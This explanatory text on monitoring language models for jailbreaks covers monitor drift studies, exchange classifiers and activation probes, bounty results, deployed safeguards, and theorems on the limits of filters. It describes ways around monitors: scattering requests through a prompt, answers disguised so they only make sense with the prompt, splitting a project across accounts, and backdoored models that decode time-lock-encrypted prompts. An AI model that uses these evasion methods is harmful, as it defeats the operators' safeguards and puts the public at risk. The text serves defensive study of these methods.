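Like a bank or an email provider, a company that runs a language model can repair a failing monitor by resetting its threshold, retraining it, shortening the response lag or giving it new information. The main threat is the *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a language model so that its safeguards fail. A jailbreak is *universal* if it works for most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can reuse it with their own questions.

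### What a monitor receives

Many monitors are themselves language models, which compute their own features from text. The operator decides which text they receive, and that choice limits what they can detect.

| What the monitor receives | Harm it can miss however well trained |
|---|---|
| The prompt | A harmless-looking prompt that leads to a harmful response |
| The response | A response that looks harmless to anyone who has not read the prompt |
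| One whole conversation | A harmful project divided among several conversations |
| All of an account's conversations | A project divided among several accounts |

A monitor can also read the guarded model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each *token* (a word or part of a word). A *linear probe* uses these activations as its features, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results to get a score. The activations come from the same conversation, so they add no new data, but they contain the results of the guarded model's processing, which may include the meaning of a disguised request. A probe gets those results with little extra computation, while a separate monitor has to repeat the processing.

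### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly a detector becomes outdated, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from users of a public chatbot, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came mostly from online forums. To simulate how jailbreaks spread, the researchers drew the other 3,000 from archived pages of a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. They took ten a day, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-rising totals.

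Researchers trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks from the prompt alone, using the first month of data, labelled by people. When they left the detector unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months.

Paying people to label every prompt each week would cost too much, so the researchers let the detector label new prompts itself. Each week they added these *self-labels* to the training data as if they were correct, and retrained the detector.

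| How the detector was trained | Jailbreaks caught after a month of human labels (0.1% false positives) | Jailbreaks caught after a week of human labels (0.3% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Never again | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, on self-labels | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Weekly, on human labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Once the detector had a month of human labels to start from, training it on its own labels cut missed jailbreaks from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent and did as well as training it on human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label nearly all of each new week's jailbreaks correctly, and training on them prepared it for the following week.

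The method was more fragile when the human labels covered only one week. Retraining monthly instead of weekly removed almost all of the gain (95.6 per cent), although monthly retraining on human labels still reached 99.8 per cent. The researchers also tried to save computation by retraining on only the half of the new prompts that the detector was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, detection fell from 99.8 to 97.8 per cent, slightly worse than never retraining. Active learning also selects uncertain items but sends them to experts, whereas here the detector labelled them itself, and these are the items it is most likely to mislabel.

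These results measure drift, not an adversary's advantage. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not design jailbreaks to get past it. They also exclude automated attacks, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks made for a single question. People wrote the jailbreaks in 2023 to get past the language models of the day, before this detector existed. The 3,000 prompts from the voting website also contain only 76 different jailbreaks, so the detector often received one it had already been trained on.

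An adaptive adversary would search for a jailbreak that the detector scores as clearly harmless. Human labels would correct that mistake at the next retraining. If the detector labeled its own training data, it would add the jailbreak as a harmless example, and each retraining could entrench the error.

### Judging a prompt by its effect

The wording of a jailbreak can change completely, but it still has to make a model answer harmful questions. That effect is a conserved feature, and Piet and colleagues built a second method, *active monitoring*, to test for it:

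1. Check the model's response with a toxicity classifier, and continue only if it looks harmful.
2. Use a language model to separate the suspected jailbreak from the question attached to it.
3. Attach ten other harmful questions in turn, each about a different kind of harm, and give the results to a small test model.
4. Report a jailbreak if the responses contain at least five kinds of harm.

The last step counts kinds of harm because some prompts work for only one question. With these prompts, the test model tends to answer the original question even when the researchers attach a new one, so all ten responses contain the same kind of harm. As in the sandbox test for malicious PDFs, the researchers run the prompt and observe what happens.

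Active monitoring did worse than the retrained detector on the 2023 data. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, it caught 95.9 per cent of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response and 81.5 per cent of all attempts. Its false alarms included plainly harmful questions that the test model answered without a jailbreak.

The order reversed on unfamiliar attacks, which the researchers generated with two automated methods that do not appear in the 2023 data. Among the prompts that produced harmful responses, the retrained detector caught 10 per cent from one method and 14 per cent from the other, while active monitoring caught 51 and 79 per cent. Many of active monitoring's misses came from step 2, because the language model could not isolate a jailbreak that was partly nonsense. An adversary who knew the method could target that step, or the toxicity classifier in step 1.

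Active monitoring starts only after the model has responded, so it is better at finding new attacks than at blocking them. Its main use may be to shorten the label delay, because analysts can add the attacks it finds to the detector's training data without waiting for someone to report them.

### Reading the prompt and the response together

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic guarded a language model with two monitors. One read the prompt, and the other read only the response as the model produced it. They used a written set of rules, the *constitution*, to generate synthetic training examples, so they did not need to wait for real attacks. The system increased computing costs by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic.

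*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this design further and found two ways around it. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking prompt and have the model reassemble them. They could also get the model to phrase its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not read the prompt.

These attacks exploit different limits. A scattered request is still present in the prompt, so a monitor could in principle detect it, but only by reassembling it as the model does. When a response's hidden meaning depends on the prompt, a monitor that reads only the response lacks the information to detect it. If the same response could also follow a harmless prompt, the monitor receives identical input in both cases, and retraining cannot separate them. Retraining could still help with the many simpler disguises that are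 recognisable without the prompt.

Disguising a question also makes the model less able to answer it. When the researchers applied two such attacks to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one and 49 per cent under the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

As a fix, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two monitors with a single *exchange classifier*. It checks the prompt, then checks the response in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt included in each check. They used the classifier that had been checking prompts and gave it the whole exchange, without training it specially for this task.

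The researchers set the thresholds of both systems so that each refused 0.1 per cent of a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations. They then gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered rewards of tens of thousands of dollars for universal jailbreaks. They counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

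### How strong that comparison is

The failure rate halved, but the counts are small. Suppose the two systems were equally robust. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 failures had a 24.5 per cent chance of occurring there. The probability of two or fewer is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

A result at least this favourable would therefore occur about one time in four even if the change had made no difference. If the exchange classifier had also received 695,000 queries and failed at the same rate, it would have had about six failures, and the probability would still be about 8 per cent, too high to settle the matter. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, so the evidence is weaker still if one tester found several variants of the same attack.

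Besides the monitor's inputs, the comparison changed the model being guarded and the size of the language model reading responses. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues do not think this difference matters much, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The exchange classifier was also larger than the old response monitor, which may explain some of the gain.

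The time testers needed is consistent with the failure rates. Four attacks on the old design got detailed answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours, but one attack is too few for a reliable average. The best reason to expect the repair to work is that the new monitor has evidence that the old response monitor lacked.

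### Adding the model's activations

The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more compute than the two monitors it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues first reduced this with a two-stage system, in which a small exchange classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. The system can tolerate many false positives from the small classifier because they only trigger a second check.

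They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. At each token t, the probe calculates

score = w · aₜ + b

where aₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. By their estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe is about 20,000 times cheaper.

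Training the probe is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token while the model is still writing. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent on those words, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore weighted each token's error by the exponential of its score, so that tokens the probe rates as harmless count for little and confident false alarms count heavily. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not stop a response.

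A test of the probe used about 7,000 recorded attacks by testers whose work had not gone into training. At a refusal rate of 0.1 per cent on ordinary conversations, about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a monitor that uses much more compute. Averaging the scores of the probe and that monitor worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging two text monitors, because the probe's rankings differed more from the text monitors' rankings than those did from each other. Because the attacks were recorded beforehand, the test does not show how the probe would perform against an adversary who adapted to it.

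The final system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5 per cent of it to an exchange classifier, and combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

| System | High-risk failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | Running cost (old design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response monitors | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
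| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found their one high-risk attack after 30 hours, and no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. At the old design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four failures. By the same calculation as before, the probability of at most one failure at that rate is about 15 per cent.

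Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. They had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and if they were no more robust than the old design, the probability of so few failures would be about 4.5 per cent. But the two later systems also had newer classifiers, and their testers faced four new questions and a different reward scale. The pooled figure therefore supports the redesign as a whole but cannot isolate the effect of the new inputs.

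Most of the fall in refusals came before the researchers changed what the monitor receives. They compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 system's 0.38 per cent, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent of exchanges. On 10 million exchanges a day, the final system would refuse 5,000 and the 2025 system 38,000.

No tester in the bounty programme got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how the final system fared against such experts. They also found that software bugs could let attacks through even when the classifier was sound. Neither retraining the classifier nor giving it new inputs would fix those bugs.

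### Repairs to deployed monitors in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar layered design. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a language model trained for the purpose then decides whether to block the response. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's activations. If the activations indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the response while a separate check decides whether to release it.

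OpenAI trains and tunes these activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Without that step, a model update can make a probe's old threshold useless, as it did in Shire and Kim's experiments. Unlike a text monitor, a probe cannot stay in place when the company replaces the model it guards.

**Thresholds.** SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The model and its monitors together refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. Since both rates rose, the safeguards may simply have become stricter.

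Anthropic openly chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. The company also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, so it must have improved something besides the margin.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got the model to help develop software exploits, and then added mitigations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a team that investigates new findings around the clock. Even if the team investigates a finding quickly, the company still has to wait for labels when the repair requires retraining.

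A monitor that reasons from a written policy can avoid that delay, because the operator can respond to a new attack by rewriting the policy. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, published in October 2025, describes such a model, and Astra's second-stage monitor is similar. But these monitors can be slow and expensive to run, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate. An operator could use the policy-based monitor first and train a classifier after collecting enough examples.

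**New inputs.** OpenAI says it plans for users who divide a cyberattack into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. A monitor that receives one conversation at a time cannot detect the combination, so for Astra the company gave its monitors wider context on users it considers high-risk. It has not said how many more attacks this catches.

To use wider context, a monitor needs stored records that link one request to the next. OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that no user asked for, but some requests from software developers have no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check each of these requests but cannot link them as parts of a single course of action or automatically pause the conversation.

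Even a complete history may not show whether a user is an attacker, because people who defend computer systems need many of the same exploits. To address this, OpenAI verifies some users and relaxes the safeguards for them. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit under standard access, and 92 per cent with an access level called Daybreak Blue. Attackers can respond by taking over a verified account, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

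### Matching the failure to the repair

These cases differ in how detection responds to simple tests, which an operator can run before choosing a repair.

| Failure | What the operator would observe | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor blocks too much or too little, though it still ranks items well | Detection returns to its old level at the intended false positive rate | Threshold |
| Jailbreaks drift away from the training examples | Refitting on recent, correctly labelled jailbreaks restores detection | Retraining |
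| The company updates the guarded model and its activations change | A probe's scores shift immediately after the update | Retrain the probe, then reset its threshold |
| A new jailbreak spreads before the monitor changes | Each refit works but comes too late | Speed |
| The response looks harmless without the prompt | Reviewers miss the harm in the response alone and find it in the whole exchange | New input: the whole exchange |
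| A user divides a project among conversations | Reviewers find the harm only in the account's history | New input: past conversations |
| Attackers and legitimate professionals send the same requests | Reviewers cannot tell them apart even from the full history | New input: verified identity |

Before using the table, an operator has to decide what counts as a miss. If an operator and a tester disagree about which responses are harmful, they will calculate different detection rates from the same results. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. It later published a list of the harms that the model's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, and a draft scale for jailbreak severity.

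### How long expert attackers take

Companies often retest a new system on old jailbreaks. OpenAI did this with Astra and found no material regressions. Such a test can confirm that earlier repairs still work, but it may reveal little about new attacks, as with the hardened PDF filters. It can even lead a company to choose the wrong repair. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested two defences on one model and found that the one that was stronger against fixed attacks was weaker against an attacker who adapted to each defence.

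Some widely quoted figures come from tests run without the monitors. OpenAI tested its models without their classifiers and found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, which favours Astra. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported what both models could do with cybersecurity safeguards disabled.

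Government testers have also attacked systems with their safeguards on. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports a similar improvement, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. UK AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with deep learning. Theorists have also proved limits on what filters for language models can achieve.

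The gain was uneven. Davies, who works at the institute, reports that testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

A longer search takes more effort from the attacker, but how much it protects the public depends on how fast the company responds. In the lag model, A is the search time. Suppose a company blocks each new jailbreak completely within 4 hours of its first use. Raising A from 10 minutes to 7 hours then cuts the share of time the system is exposed from 96 to 36 per cent. If the company takes a week, the same increase cuts it only from 99.9 to 96 per cent.

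## Limits proved for filters on language models

A monitor can fail because its input lacks the evidence it needs, or because it has too little computing power to extract evidence that is there. An email filter that receives an encrypted archive and its password but cannot decrypt anything fails in the second way, and more labelled examples do not help it. This second problem matters for language models because operators often guard a large model with a much smaller one to save money. For some models and prompts, theorists have proved that no filter with so much less computing power than the model can work.

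### Prompts that only the model can read

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider an operator who uses a filter to guard a language model they do not trust. While training the filter, its designers can send the model prompts and observe the responses. In use, the filter cannot access the model's internals and must run much faster than the model. It must also accept ordinary harmless prompts, so it cannot block everything.

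The main theorem starts from any program G that writes harmless prompts with enough randomness in their wording. If a certain cryptographic puzzle is secure, there exist a second program G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ such that:

- Prompts from G′ make M′ produce harmful responses.
- On almost all prompts from G, M′ responds exactly as an ordinary model would.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell the two programs' prompts apart, except for a small difference δ in how often it blocks them.

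Every such filter therefore has

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + δ

If δ is 1 percentage point (an invented figure), a filter that blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts catches at most 1.1 per cent of the harmful ones. δ shrinks as the numbers in the puzzle get longer.

The total variation bound has the same form, but it concerns two groups of items with similar features, whereas the two groups of prompts here are far apart. M′ distinguishes the prompts almost perfectly, and a filter with as much computing power could do the same. The operator therefore needs more computation on the existing data, not a new source of data. Retraining does not help because the theorem covers every filter within the speed limit, however it was trained.

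### The idea of the proof

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which its maker can create quickly but others can solve only through a long calculation. Running many computers in parallel does not speed this up, because each step depends on the previous result. In the puzzle that Ball and colleagues use, which dates from 1996, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The maker creates n by multiplying two secret primes, and knowing them provides a shortcut. If n has 2,048 binary digits, the shortcut takes about 3,000 multiplications, whether t is a million or a trillion.

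The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the puzzle's solution. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. A program that writes text chooses much of its wording at random, and G′ uses the digits to make those choices, so its prompts read like those from G. M′ recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. If a fast filter could recognise these prompts, it could also reveal something about the puzzle's solution without the long calculation, which would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

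Nobody has proved that assumption, although decades of experience support it. A quantum computer that could factor n would find the shortcut. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to those puzzles.

### How large the computing gap must be

In the formal theorem, M′ needs about t steps per token, and the filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. The theorem does not specify ε. If ε were 1/2 and t were a trillion, the limit would be around a million steps. The theorem does not cover a filter that always uses a tenth of the model's computation, because a tenth of t exceeds t^ε once t is large enough.

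Many real monitors may therefore be too strong for the theorem to apply. A monitor with 4 billion parameters uses about a seventh as much computation per token as a model with 27 billion, the sizes in Cunningham and colleagues' cost estimate. But the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning or run a program before it answers, while a prompt filter may read the prompt only once. The gap in total computation widens if an operator lets the model reason for longer without giving the monitor more computation.

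### Cooperating models, responses and rewritten prompts

Ball and colleagues also proved limits for a model that cooperates with the attacker, for filters that check responses, and for filters that rewrite prompts. In the table, an *efficient* filter is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| What the filter does | What the attacker and model share | Assumption | Filters that fail |
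|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | No secret | The time-lock puzzle is secure | Those much faster than the model |
| Blocks prompts | A secret key | One-way functions exist | All efficient filters |
| Blocks prompts | The model's public key, which the filter also has | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters |
| Blocks responses | Not applicable | The time-lock puzzle is secure | All efficient filters, even those slower than the model |
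| Rewrites prompts | A secret key | An undetectable watermark survives the rewriting | All efficient filters limited to those edits |

In the theorem on responses, the filter receives both the prompt and the response. The theorem states that for every model M, there are a model M′ of similar speed and a standard of harm H′ such that M′ produces responses that are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from M's. In the proof, the response contains a hidden message, and H′ counts the response as harmful because of that message. H′ represents the response's consequences in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that if H′ were computable, it would itself be a filter.

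This theorem matters most when harm is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. By contrast, someone who asks for instructions has to be able to read them, so they must either be in plain language, which a filter can also read, or in a form the user has a way to decode.

Some harms are easy to check for, such as the leak of a known secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched each response for a fixed list of secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. Even this filter depends on the form of the response, because a search for exact text can miss a secret that the model has spelled backwards.

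A filter that rewrites prompts might scramble a hidden message. The theorem rules out this defense only if the attacker has a watermark that survives every edit the filter can make, and nobody knows how to make one that provably survives arbitrary edits. A thorough paraphrase may therefore still work, though it can also change the meaning of an honest user's prompt.

### Judging an output by its meaning

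*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had earlier derived limits that do not depend on a cryptographic assumption. One concerns models that write programs. Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable, unless all behaviours count as acceptable or none do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. A filter can still avoid missing harmful programs by blocking every program it cannot verify, if the operator accepts the false positives.

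The other theorem assumes that the model can encode its output with any reversible code and that the user knows how to decode it. For any forbidden text and any allowed text, some code turns the first into the second. A filter that reads only the output cannot determine which code was used, so if it must block forbidden content in every coded form, it has to block either everything or nothing.

The filter in this theorem does not know the code. Glukhov and colleagues say that the result does not apply to a filter that considers inputs and outputs together, as an exchange classifier does. But such a filter may still face a computational problem. If the prompt describes the code as a complicated program, the filter may have to run the program to find out what the output means.

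The theorem also allows codes that no attacker could prepare. For example, a user who wanted a model to disguise a particular set of instructions as a particular poem would already need the instructions. In practice, attackers need a code, such as encryption, that works on text they have not seen, and simple codes of this kind usually produce visible gibberish.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an extreme attack on a filter that permits only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The user asks for a forbidden answer one binary digit at a time, each in a separate conversation. At 8 digits per character, a 2,000-character answer would take 16,000 conversations, and the model would have to compose exactly the same answer every time. Limiting requests per account would make this attack very slow.

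### Whether some harm always remains

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, a paper from July 2026, examine whether safety training and filters together can reduce harmful responses to zero. They call safety training *support-preserving* if every response that was possible before training remains possible afterwards:

if P_before(y | x) > 0, then P_after(y | x) > 0

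Here x is a prompt and y is a response. A *bounded* filter can query the model at most q times for each prompt. The paper's main proposition is that if the trained model can still produce harmful responses to some prompts, every bounded filter leaves a harmful share of at least c_q, where c_q > 0.

The proposition cannot hold for every filter, because one that refuses every prompt causes no harm. It does hold for a filter that must return one of q responses sampled from the model. If each response is independently harmful with probability p, the probability that all q are harmful, leaving the filter no harmless response to return, is p^q. With p at 50 per cent and q at 16, this happens about once in 65,000 prompts. A proof that harm stays above zero therefore gives little information about how much remains. The paper also gives a lower limit for filters that learn only statistical averages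 from the model, but this limit falls in proportion to the number of queries. Dutt and colleagues give only sketches of the proofs.

They also tested filters on real models, using prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. Their simplest filter sampled q responses and returned the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score.

| Model | Harmful responses, q = 1 | Harmful responses, q = 16 | Harmful responses, q = 64 |
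|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret the remaining harm as a floor, but their experiment cannot distinguish a fundamental limit from a weak filter. The largest model's rate fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 samples, so it might have kept falling with more. The experiment also used keywords to determine which responses counted as harmful, and many of the harmful responses that got past the filters presented their content as education or analysis. A filter that could recognize such responses might do much better with the same number of samples.

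### Where the theorems leave room for a defence

Ball and colleagues prove that some models and prompts defeat a filter, not that typical ones do. M′ contains both a procedure for recovering hidden messages and the set of harmful requests. In the time-lock version, the hidden message is so short that it works more like an item number on a list than a written request. An ordinary model has no such recovery procedure, so the attacker's prompt usually has to explain how to decode the message, and a filter can look for that explanation.

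Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography often look contrived until someone exploits them. In 2016, thieves used a flaw once considered a theoretical edge case to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts as software. The theorems apply most directly to an operator who filters a model from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier could have built a decoding procedure into the model.

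**Drawbacks for the attacker.** Decoding takes computation and can make the model's answers worse, as it did with the disguises Cunningham and colleagues tested. A hidden prompt gets the attacker past only the prompt filter. A monitor on the response can still catch an answer in plain language, so the attacker has to disguise the response as well.

A filter can block visibly disguised text, such as encrypted text, without decoding it. As with packed programs, this works only if few harmless users send similar text. If 2 per cent of harmless conversations contain unreadable text, as might happen on a service for programmers, an operator who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent can block at most 5 per cent of the attacks that use such text. This defence fails against the prompts in the proof because they look like ordinary text.

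The main theorem does not cover a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why an operator who had such a filter would still use the untrusted model, since the filter would probably cost as much to run. But the operator could run the filter on only a sample of prompts. If it checks a random 1 per cent, an attacker who sends 200 disguised prompts has an 87 per cent chance of having at least one checked. The operator can then suspend the account, even if retraining could never teach a cheaper filter to recognise the prompts.

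The theorems also assume that the filter cannot read the model's activations the way a probe can. Once the model has decrypted a request and started to act on it, its activations should contain some trace of the request, but a simple probe may miss that trace, especially if the model was built to hide it. Glukhov and colleagues leave such methods outside their theorems too, but expect guarantees for them to be hard to establish.

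### Removing dangerous material from training

An operator can also reduce the model's ability to cause harm, so that safety depends less on the filter. Dutt and colleagues suggest that lasting improvements may require changing what a model can represent. This matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove any filter that comes with them.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and training environments but kept general coding skills. It did not want the open release to advance the frontier of hacking ability.

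*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills and 33.3 per cent for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement and left about five sixths of it.

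One likely reason for the small effect is that the company started from a model that was already trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the new model probably kept what K3 had learned about hacking. The company also chose to preserve general coding skill, which helps a model find flaws in software.

In December, the British government's testers compared the released model with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two performed about equally, although neither completed the hardest network. Users may also be able to restore some of the lost ability by training the downloaded model on hacking material or pasting that material into a prompt. A company can test for this before publishing the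 weights but cannot recall them afterwards.
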